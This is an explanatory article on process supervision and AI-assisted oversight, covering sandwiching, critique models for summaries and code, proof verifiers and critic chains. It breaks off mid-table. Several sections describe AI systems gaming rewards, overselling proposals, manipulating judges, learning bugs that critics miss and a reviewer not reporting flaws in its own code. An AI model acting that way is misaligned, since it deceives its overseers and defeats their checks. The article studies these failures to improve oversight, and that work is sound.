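# AI-assisted judgment of reasoning steps that people cannot evaluate alone

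## Why some reasoning steps exceed what a person can judge alone

AI systems learn largely from feedback. A person or a program scores a system's attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Under *outcome supervision*, the score depends on the final result, such as whether a Go program wins its game. Under *process supervision*, a person or another model judges each step without waiting to see the final result, and the score depends on those judgments.

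Process supervision appeals to people who worry about *reward hacking*, in which a system gains reward in ways its designers did not intend. A system has little to gain from rigging a result that nobody scores. But a judge can approve only the steps they recognize as good, and some of the most useful steps an AI system could take are ones that people would not think of or understand. Several researchers have therefore proposed giving the judge AI help. It is an open question whether approval with such help is worth as much as approval the judge reached alone.

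### What counts as a step

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from the research organization Ought, calls a system process-based if it relies on a breakdown of the task that people can understand and if people directly supervise its reasoning steps. An outcome-based system is optimized end to end for the final result.

In one worked example, a person reviews the literature to find out whether iron supplements will do them good or harm. The person first specifies what kind of iron and which benefits they are asking about, and how the answer will affect their decision. They then search for papers and check whether each study addresses the question in a similar population, whether it is a randomized controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low. They discard any study that fails one of these tests and combine the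 rest into an answer. If no studies remain, they broaden the question and search again.

Each item is a step in Ought's sense, a short task that means something on its own. A person can demonstrate it, or grade someone else's attempt, without knowing how the review will end. Working out how to split up a task is also a step the system can learn.

A system can have separate parts without reasoning in steps that a person can follow. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, consists of three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of the game world. But training adjusts all three together to increase reward, so that network need not represent the game in a form a person would recognize.

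Many tasks allow either approach. A developer could train an AI business adviser on the returns from its decisions, so that it learns to make choices that look good in hindsight. Or the adviser could learn to make choices that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, and Ought recommended early on that the supervisor have AI tools for evaluating those choices thoroughly. One advantage of judging in foresight is that training doesn't have to wait for outcomes, which for a thirty-year forecast would come too late to use.

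### Two different reasons to expect safety

Ought's safety argument depends on people understanding what a system's components do. Outcome measures only approximate what people want, and a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the sensors or institutions behind a measure than to do what the measure was for. Stuhlmüller and Byun write that people may be able to avoid this failure if they know what each component is for and have good arguments that it does that job. Keeping the opaque computation inside each component small also helps because it leaves little room to hide things.

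In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) describes training a system to produce plans that look good to people for achieving some goal. Its reward depends on whether a plan makes sense to them, not on how well it works in practice. To cheat, the system would have to manipulate the fairly simple process of a person reading and approving a plan. It would gain nothing from manipulating the wider world.

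In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes (2023) describes this version as a loop, which he reconstructed after a long exchange with Karnofsky. The system thinks alone for a limited time, without live internet access, though it can use a stored copy of the internet. It then proposes an action in the world, such as sending a particular email. In a small fraction of cases, the developers freeze everything at that point, and a judge assesses how reasonable the proposal looks without carrying it out. The developers update the model on that assessment, and the update covers only what the system did since the previous step ended. Otherwise, the action goes ahead and the loop starts again.

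These rules keep the consequences of the system's actions out of its training signal. If a slightly manipulative email happened to help the project, training could not reinforce it for that reason. Byrnes agrees that this works against the gradual, unnoticed reinforcement of power-seeking, which is the problem it targets. It isn't meant to stop a system that behaves well throughout training and later turns on its overseers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues have since built a training method, *MONA* (2025), on the same separation of approval from consequences.

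The two rationales differ on what a step may contain. If a system thinks unobserved for five hours and then proposes an email, that still counts as process supervision under Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes explains it, because the judge assesses the email before anyone sends it. For Ought, those five hours would be the kind of opaque computation to avoid. Byrnes at first considered the word "process" "almost a shell game" because every proposal in the chain is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody inspected.

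Karnofsky's version also trains the system to print proposals that look better to the judge than they are. Byrnes expects the accompanying explanations to drift toward subtle manipulation, and toward outright disinformation where the judge cannot check them. Karnofsky replies that a habit of overselling proposals is not the sort that leads to an AI system escaping control, and Byrnes tentatively accepts this. Even if the overselling is harmless in that sense, the judge's approval may not be good evidence that a proposal is sound.

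### Where the judge's approval runs out

A process-supervised system cannot learn to prefer steps that its judge cannot recognize as good. We can call this limit the *endorsability ceiling*. Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that it is low.

Suppose an AI system is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what steel tempering temperature the factory uses. This may be an excellent idea, but to know that, a person judging the proposal would have to understand a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy, as well as everything that has happened in the project so far. The system already has that history, but the judge would have to redo much of the project to acquire it, which would make the audit about as much work as the project itself.

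Byrnes argues that the audit must do more than confirm that the email makes sense, which a competent engineer could do with a paragraph of explanation. A human employee who proposes the email has already ruled out most of the useless alternatives, because even a lazy employee cares somewhat about what follows from it. A process-supervised system gets no reward for what follows. Byrnes compares it to a person who always believes that the world will end just before the email goes out, and that the boss will then pass eternal judgment on how the email looked. Training therefore doesn't favor a useful question to the supplier over a useless one that looks equally sensible. So the audit must be able, in principle, to pick the one proposal that advances the project out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 that resemble it.

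To illustrate how much harder that is with invented numbers, suppose a judge is right about 99 proposals in 100, whether they are good or bad. If she sees only the useful email, she will almost certainly approve it. If the system could just as easily propose any of 999 useless lookalikes, she would approve about ten of those too, and training would not favor the useful email over them. Among a million candidates, she would approve about ten thousand useless ones.

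Another of Byrnes's examples concerns a project to build cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The system reports that it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser intensity and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on whether the system really is unsure, which the judge cannot see. She can ask whether she and her AI assistants would be unsure in its place, but they may know things that the system doesn't, or it may know things that they don't. A cleverer assistant would not obviously help, because the judge lacks a fact about the system's internal state.

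Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, is the standard example of a strong action whose reasons people could not follow. Expert players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing the way AlphaGo did. Cotra (2021) writes in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that the later AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not even reliably recognize as good. Both programs could learn such moves because a game of Go can be scored exactly, without human judgment. If a person had graded each move on whether it made sense, training would probably have eliminated move 37.

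How much this kind of supervision reduces a system's performance in practice is less certain than the examples suggest. Byrnes thinks that for very capable systems the loss could be unbounded, meaning that a supervised system might achieve nothing of significance. But he assumes a learner that plans with an internal model of the world and improves by reinforcement, and he warns that his conclusions may not carry over to language models. That caveat seems important for the airplane example. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing proposes mostly sensible emails before the first audit, so the judge has fewer lookalikes to weed out. Byrnes also grants that for the systems of 2023, supervision might not have reduced performance at all, and might even have improved it.

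He thinks very thorough, slow, AI-assisted audits would mitigate the limit but not eliminate it.

### Better judgment or borrowed trust

Four forms of help recur in the research. In a *critique*, a model points out a specific flaw in a piece of work, and the judge sees both the work and the critique. In *debate*, two AI advisers argue against each other before a judge. In *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argues for one answer, and in the *open* variant the adviser chooses the answer. *Iterated amplification* repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person helped by copies of the previous model.

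When one of these methods makes a judge's verdicts more accurate, there are two possible explanations. The help may have improved the judge's own judgment. For example, a critic points to a line of code, and the judge looks at it and sees the bug, so it no longer matters whether the critic is reliable. Or the help may have led the judge to rely on the assistant. In that case, the judge looks at the line and cannot tell whether anything is wrong, but reaches the same verdict and rejects the code because the critic is usually right.

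In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes what it would take to stay with the first reading. Every answer that people rely on should trace back to a situation in which a human judge fully understood why it was correct, and the judge should defer very little to the model. In a debate, a judge who thinks one side argued much better but left some questions open should still report even odds. Bowman accepts that many debates would then end without a verdict, and that the approach fails if even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. Under these rules, AI help lets a person judge more steps, but only those whose explanation the person can follow.

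Karnofsky describes a case in which one AI system flags another as deceptive, and people have to decide which of the two is deceiving them. Perhaps most such disputes will be too hard for people to follow, and the arguments that convince them will have little to do with which system is truthful.

When people approve a step because they trust an assistant, they no longer understand why the step is good, so Ought's reason for expecting safety no longer applies, at least to that step. Karnofsky's reason still partly holds, because real-world consequences still play no role in training. But reward now depends on the assistant as well as the human reader, so the model being trained can gain reward by exploiting the assistant's weaknesses.

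### Sandwiching and the two baselines

To test whether help improves people's judgments, researchers need to know the right answers, which the people being helped cannot work out alone. Cotra proposed a method she called *sandwiching* to solve this problem. Researchers pick a model whose ability at some task lies between that of two groups of people. The less able group gets help and tries to reproduce the judgments of the more able group, which serve as the answer key. People who cannot program might supervise a coding model, with software engineers as the standard, or people who barely know French might supervise a model translating into it. The help might include using models to explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, splitting the problem among many people, or getting the supervised model to explain itself in simpler terms. Samuel Bowman and colleagues later ran an experiment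 of this design with human participants and a chatbot.

In the discussion under her post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should be used in training, because a method that draws on expert knowledge has not been shown to work without it. The same commenter doubted that the problem would be easy to solve, and gave the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but relies on a lawyer who doesn't fully understand her wishes, because she doesn't know the law herself. Although people have faced this problem for centuries, the commenter would still expect an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract. That is a prediction about the size of the gap, which sandwiching can measure.

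The design needs experts who perform better than the model, and they become scarcer as models improve. Cotra's working assumption is that techniques that succeed across several fields and levels of human skill would probably keep working once a model is slightly better than everyone, though by then no expert could confirm it.

An assisted judge's score means little without a baseline. The *unaided baseline* is the judge's accuracy without assistance. Another commenter suggested this comparison as a simpler test of whether a tool improves supervision, for cases where a full sandwich is impractical. The *deference baseline* is the accuracy the judge would reach by always accepting the AI system's answer. In a sandwich, the AI system is better at the task than the judge, so believing it is already a good strategy.

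An invented example shows how the two can disagree. A model answers 100 questions and gets 85 right. A human judge has to say of each answer whether it is right. Alone, she gives 60 correct verdicts. With help, she decides as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is right | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Model's answer is wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

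She judged 80 answers correctly, accepting 75 right ones and rejecting 5 wrong ones. That is 20 more than she got right alone, but 5 fewer than if she had accepted every answer without reading it.

In general, let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of right answers that she rejects. Her accuracy is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. This exceeds *p*, the accuracy she would get by always deferring to the model, only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. When *p* is 0.85, she has to reject wrong answers at more than 5.7 times the rate at which she rejects right ones, but in the example the ratio is only about 2.8. When *p* is 0.95, the ratio has to exceed 19. A judge whose skill stays the same therefore falls further behind deference as the model improves.

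Her verdicts still have some value, even though she would have been right more often by deferring to the model. Of the 85 answers she accepted, 75 were right, or 88 percent, which is slightly better than the model's own 85 percent. For a training scheme that rewards whatever she approves, though, it matters more that she accepted two thirds of the wrong answers.

The gain from 60 to 80 also doesn't prove that she judged any better. If she accepted the model's verdict on 80 questions chosen at random and decided the other 20 as well as she does alone, she could expect 68 correct verdicts from the first group and 12 from the second, for a total of 80. Choosing at random this way can't raise her expected score above 85, the model's own score. To exceed 85, she would have to recognize when to overrule the model, or follow a second assistant that could identify those cases.

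## Models that point out flaws in summaries and code

A critique lets the judge check one claim about one part of a piece of work instead of searching all of it for mistakes, and confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested critiques of summaries in 2022 and of computer code in 2024. In both studies, people judged the work itself, as they would under process supervision.

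### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarize one aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. One example concerned the setting of a story whose narrator admires a quiet king. The summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game.

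The critic learned by imitation. Contractors, called labelers, first wrote summaries, and a model trained on them produced new ones. The labelers then wrote critiques of those summaries, and the next model was trained on the critiques. In a third round, they marked which of that model's critiques were valid and helpful. One model learned all these tasks together, so the critic had the same knowledge as the summarizer.

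In the main experiment, labelers received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question and a summary, and wrote as many different critiques of the summary as they could. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt one with a click and edit it. The summaries came from the model, from labelers trying to write a good one, or from labelers who had planted a subtle flaw. Those who planted flaws also described them in writing, and later checked whether other labelers had found them.

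Labelers with model critiques found about 50% more flaws overall than labelers working alone. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27%.

The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of unassisted ones. But the critic led labelers to write more critiques. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

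Many of the extra critiques were also trivial. The largest increase was in minor errors, although labelers found more major and critical ones too. In a random sample of the model's output, all five critiques of a summary about human rights concerned the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". Two of the five recommended the wrong correction, and a labeler rejected both.

The labelers could check any critique against the passage, but they edited only 15% of the model critiques they adopted, and the experiment did not record how carefully they checked the rest. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not very hard for people. The instructions also told labelers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so they could probably have found many of the missed flaws if they had read on. The result is good evidence that critiques direct people's attention to the right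 place, but weaker evidence that critiques let people judge work they could not have judged with more time.

### Bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written for users. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors rated several critiques of the same code, a second model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

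For most of the training code, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into a ChatGPT answer and described it as if they had caught it in review. The contractor then checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. Knowing the bug made critiques much easier to rate. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse.

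In the tests with human reviewers, the researchers pre-filled the review form with CriticGPT's comments, each attached to the lines it concerned. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete these comments and add new ones. They could also run the code and consult reference manuals. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example when working alone.

The critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors working alone. On naturally occurring errors, raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a contractor's 63% of the time. In 60% of comparisons, they preferred a critique by a contractor who used CriticGPT to one by a contractor who worked alone. Contractors who used CriticGPT also missed fewer serious problems.

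But the assisted contractors were no more thorough than CriticGPT working alone. They helped by filtering out some of its invented bugs and nitpicks. Models produced both much more often than people working alone did, and assisted contractors fell in between.

Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list is more likely to include any given problem. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many candidate critiques and choosing among them by predicted rating plus a bonus for length. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques included more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

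In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

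The one experiment that measured whether reviewers reached the right verdict found no significant benefit from the model's critiques. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem without running any code. Only one of the solutions passed the problem's tests. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get a correct solution to such problems, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. They suspect this imbalance is why the critic missed the bugs.

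### A flaw the reviewer can reproduce

One example from the 2024 study is a function that should open a file only if it is inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution converts the requested location to a full path and checks that the path begins with the text `/safedir`. A reviewer might test the function with a file inside the folder, which it opens, and a password file elsewhere, which it refuses to open. Based on those two tests, she would approve the code.

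CriticGPT attached a comment to the line with the check. It warned that a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder, or with a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. Suppose the comment also suggested a specific input, `/safedir_old/keys.txt`. The reviewer can see what the check does with it:

```
"/safedir/report.txt".startswith("/safedir")      True
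"/safedir_old/keys.txt".startswith("/safedir")    True
```

She creates the second file and calls the function, which opens a file it should have refused. She may never have thought of this input herself, but she now knows the code is wrong.

A suggested fix has to be checked separately from the bug it addresses. CriticGPT recommended comparing the folders that the two paths share, or using a more robust method. Comparing shared folders blocks `/safedir_old`, but ChatGPT's code does not follow symbolic links when it works out the full path, so a link inside `/safedir` could still lead to a file outside it. A reviewer who confirmed the bug but accepted the first suggested fix without checking it would still approve insecure code.

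The same critique also flagged the function for opening files in read-only mode. The researchers list this among the issues whose severity CriticGPT overstated. Because the comment specified the line and the supposed harm, the reviewer could dismiss it herself.

A critique that only asserts a flaw gives the labeler nothing to check, so the labeler can accept it only on trust. In the summary study, a summary of an article about one city's response to the coronavirus included the claim that the city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from infection hotspots. One model critique said only that something was inaccurate and should be removed, and the labeler marked it unhelpful. Another said that the article never claimed the ship was being used that way, and the labeler marked it helpful.

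### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A model may fail to mention a flaw because it did not detect the flaw or because it cannot put it into words. To separate these causes, Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. When discriminating, the model gives only the probability that an answer contains a flaw, whereas a critique has to state the flaw so that a person can recognize it.

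They put the three abilities on one scale by using them to choose between answers:

- For generation, they measured the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- For discrimination, the model wrote two answers to a question, and they kept the one it considered less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model criticized both answers, a person judged how valid and severe each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious one.

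Suppose that in 100 pairs of answers, the model's probabilities favor the better answer 70 times, but a person relying on its critiques picks it only 60 times. In at least 10 pairs, then, the model had information about a flaw in the worse answer that its critiques did not convey to the person.

The researchers found such a gap for summaries, and it stayed about the same size as models grew. They also found one for a type of logic puzzle in which the model has to satisfy a list of conditions at once. A critique there only has to name a condition that the answer fails to satisfy, which is easy to check. For adding numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the probabilities. The critiques had an advantage in this comparison because a checker discarded the wrong ones, while nobody corrected the probabilities.

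The summary result may overstate the model's knowledge of particular flaws. Saunders and colleagues note that the model could have recognized the style of a labeler who tended to write poor summaries, without finding a flaw in the summary itself. McAleese and colleagues found the opposite problem with code when they trained separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that such predictions did not reliably measure a model's knowledge.

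Saunders and colleagues argue that a gap between a model's ability to write answers and its ability to critique them also matters for training. If a model can write a good answer but cannot explain what is wrong with a worse one, a judge who relies on its critiques has no reason to prefer the good answer. Training on that judge's approval would favor answers that look good despite flaws the model cannot explain.

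### Code review with current models

The early critics saw a question and a short piece of code, while today's reviewers work on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a larger program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer, which can read the whole code base and run code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could do both. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

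Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that sends several AI agents to look for bugs in parallel and then verify them. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have broken login checks for a service, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, whereas models in 2024 often invented flaws. That figure includes only the mistakes that engineers noticed and marked. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

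*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, provides an independent measure of progress. The study used 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. AI reviewers examined the changes without being told that a bug was there. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on a company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project. Misleading comments in the code also caused some reviewers to make mistakes.

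Benchmarks like this don't include a human judge. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Some reviewed alone, some started from a review by GPT-4, and some started from a review that correctly listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-generated.

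Developers given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more serious ones. They also concentrated on the lines the review had flagged, which could make them less likely to notice bugs elsewhere. Even developers given a perfect list of issues saved no time, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. This checking is a good sign that they were judging carefully, but a reviewer under time pressure would have a reason to skip it.

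GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a stronger critic would be most likely to help with serious problems. More recent field evidence mostly concerns preferences. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that offered an AI review at the start to one that answered questions on request, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show whether they caught more bugs.

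AI and human reviewers also raise different issues. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10% of the improvements people had suggested, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

### What a critic's silence shows

A critique can prove that a step is bad by giving an input on which the step fails. Under process supervision, the judge must also recognize good steps, and no single critique can prove that a step is good. She has to infer it from the absence of convincing critiques, so the reliability of her approval depends on how likely the critic was to find and report a flaw if there was one.

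Suppose 20 of every 100 code changes contain a serious bug, and a critic catches 72% of them, about the rate Claude Opus 5 achieved on public projects. The critic flags about 14 and misses about 6. If it raises no false alarms, the other 86 changes get a clean review, including the 6 it missed. A clean review therefore lowers the risk of a serious bug from 20% to about 7%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. The 72% rate may also be too high, because the benchmark counts only bugs that people eventually found.

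Developers sometimes deliberately limit the comments an AI reviewer posts. OpenAI's team designed its reviewer to post a comment only if the expected benefit exceeded the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Suppose a real bug report saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should then comment only when it estimates more than a 37.5% chance that the bug is real. If it estimates a 30% chance that a change contains a serious bug, it posts nothing, and the programmer sees the same clean review as for a change with no suspected problems. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They want the checks used in training to be more sensitive, since false alarms do less harm there.

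The system being trained can also adapt to the critic. If it learns to produce only bugs that the critic misses, all 20 buggy changes in the example get a clean review, and the risk after a clean review is still 20%. When the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT looked for bugs that a critic sometimes missed, the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. Training that rewards approved code would favor such bugs without anyone looking for them.

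The critic must also report the flaws it finds. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz and colleagues monitor whether it learns to game its own checks. They have no direct way to measure this, so they compare how programmers respond to its comments. Programmers changed their code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by AI, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. The researchers conclude that oversight has not been meaningfully weakened. But the comparison covers only the comments that the reviewer posted, so a reviewer that did not report one kind of bug in its own code could still score well.

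Planted bugs test a critic more directly, because researchers know what it should report. But the result applies only to the kinds of bugs they planted. One version of CriticGPT learned to ignore many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors inserted, so when it reported no such errors, that was weak evidence that the code was sound.

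## Proofs checked by models, by other models and by formal proof checkers

A mathematical proof shows every step. To judge one, a person needs only the earlier steps and enough mathematics, whereas judging the email to the bolt supplier would require knowing the history of the whole project. For many proofs, though, almost no reader knows enough mathematics. The critics in the last section wrote for human reviewers, but in mathematics, developers now train critics whose comments go mostly to other models.

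### A proof writer, a verifier and a check on the verifier

Models are usually trained in mathematics with outcome supervision, which rewards correct final answers. But a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a number. Models trained this way also tend to judge flawed proofs valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek instead rewarded a model for the quality of its proofs.

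The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. They then trained a *verifier* to read a proof, list its problems and predict the score. Its reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s′* is the verifier's. The verifier scores the proof as a whole, but its analysis has to go through the key steps, so this is close to process supervision with a model as the judge.

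That reward depends on the score but not on the listed problems, so a verifier could earn it by correctly giving a bad proof 0 for an invented reason. So the mathematicians also rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct score supported by invented problems earned little or nothing.

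On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained with rewards for earning high ratings from it. Independent ratings by mathematicians would have been more convincing.

The verifier was then used to train the proof writer, which had to write a proof and assess it. The writer's reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the writer earns nothing for claiming the proof is perfect, but 0.24 for accurately describing the fatal error. If the verifier and the writer both rate the proof perfect, the writer earns 1. The scheme therefore rewards honesty only about flaws that the verifier can find. If the verifier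 mistakes a flawed proof for a sound one, the writer earns the full reward by calling it perfect.

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and mathematicians took longer to label the proofs, so the researchers automated the labeling. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every analysis that reported a problem. If enough of the upheld analyses gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof received 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

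The best evidence for the method comes from outside this loop, from mathematicians who graded the final proofs. They found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For these problems the system started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. The researchers also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but their own verifier graded those proofs.

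### Judging a critique instead of the work

Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one, which made the meta-verifier practical. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that judging a critique should likewise be easier than judging the work, that judging a critique of the critique should be easier still, and so on indefinitely. If so, a person could oversee work far beyond her own ability by judging critiques at a high enough level.

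The first test involved only people: 32 graduates worked on multiple-choice exam questions, 64 per subject. At the bottom level, people answered a question and showed their reasoning. At the first level of critique, a person read two such answers, compared them and gave their own answer. At the second, a person read two of those comparisons and the original answers, and so on.

On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% at the bottom level to 83%, 91% and 94% at the first, second and third levels of critique. Participants spent about 15 minutes on a question at every level. But a third-level verdict draws on six earlier contributions, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among seven people who each answered alone, which reached 86%. A vote without critiques would therefore have given about 20 of the 27 points of improvement. The remaining gain is real but small, and the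 last step, from 91% to 94%, is a difference of two questions out of 64.

The second experiment is closer to the purpose of the method, because people judged an AI system that was better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, participants alone got 44% right and Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-72B got 63%. People who read the model's answers got 69%, and those who also read its critiques of those answers got 70%. At the third level they fell to 66%, while deferring to the model's latest critiques would have achieved 64%. On an English reading test with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 67% to 64% between the second and third levels, but participants' confidence did not fall. The 64% was just below what deferring to that model's latest critiques would have achieved.

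The researchers had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. That makes sense if the aim is to see critiques change answers. But a model's critiques are most likely to repeat its mistakes on the questions it always gets wrong, and those are the questions on which an overseer most needs help.

When models filled every role, they gained little from critique. Wen and colleagues examined how a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, used the two verdicts it received. When both were right, its own verdict was right at least 97% of the time, but when both were wrong, it recovered the right answer in fewer than 2% of cases at all three levels of critique. Stronger models would presumably recover more often, but in this experiment the higher critics mostly repeated the verdicts they received.

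### Where the chain of critics ends

Every chain of critics ends with one that no other critic checks. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the last critic was a person who had read everything earlier in the chain and could still work on the question herself. In DeepSeek's training, it was the meta-verifier, which relied on mathematicians' ratings of a sample of analyses. Another model to check the meta-verifier would have needed its own ratings. The experts took no part in the last two rounds, which rested on the assumption that models trained on the earlier ratings would stay reliable on harder proofs. The competition results support that assumption up to olympiad level but don't show how far beyond that level it holds.

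In the automatic labeling, the meta-verifier examined only analyses that reported a problem, so it could not catch flaws that the verifier had overlooked. Adding more levels to the chain would not fix this. The only protection was to run the verifier again. How well that works depends on how often models find wrong steps and whether repeated attempts miss the same ones.

### How well models find wrong steps

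In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a paper from Amazon, Wang, Singh and colleagues measured the first of these. Their main test consists of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A typical solution has about nine steps, about four of them wrong. The score, *balanced F1*, is 2*rs*/(*r* + *s*), where *r* is the share of wrong steps that a model flags and *s* is the share of right steps that it leaves alone. A model that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

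OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus flagged 62.5% of the wrong steps, missing roughly 290 of about 780. Its score implies that it left about 90% of the correct steps unflagged. Both models are several releases old, and newer ones probably do better. The test checks only where a model locates an error, so a model could flag a wrong step for a mistaken reason and still get credit. DeepSeek built its meta-verifier to catch this kind of mistake.

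### Why similar jurors add little to a vote

One remedy is to have several models judge the same step and accept the majority's judgment. Whether this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Let each juror be right with probability *p*, and count a vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One vote then has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If the votes of any two jurors have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* votes has variance

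*p*(1 − *p*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

The (1 − *ρ*)/*n* term shrinks as the jury grows, but the *ρ* term does not, because it comes from questions that mislead all the jurors together. If the jurors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the variance falls toward zero as more are added, whereas if they always agree, *ρ* is 1 and the variance is the same for a thousand jurors as for one.

In the table's example, each juror is right 80% of the time, so a single vote has variance 0.16. The table converts correlation into accuracy using a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) in which some questions are harder than others for every juror.

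| Correlation between jurors | Variance of the average of five votes | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
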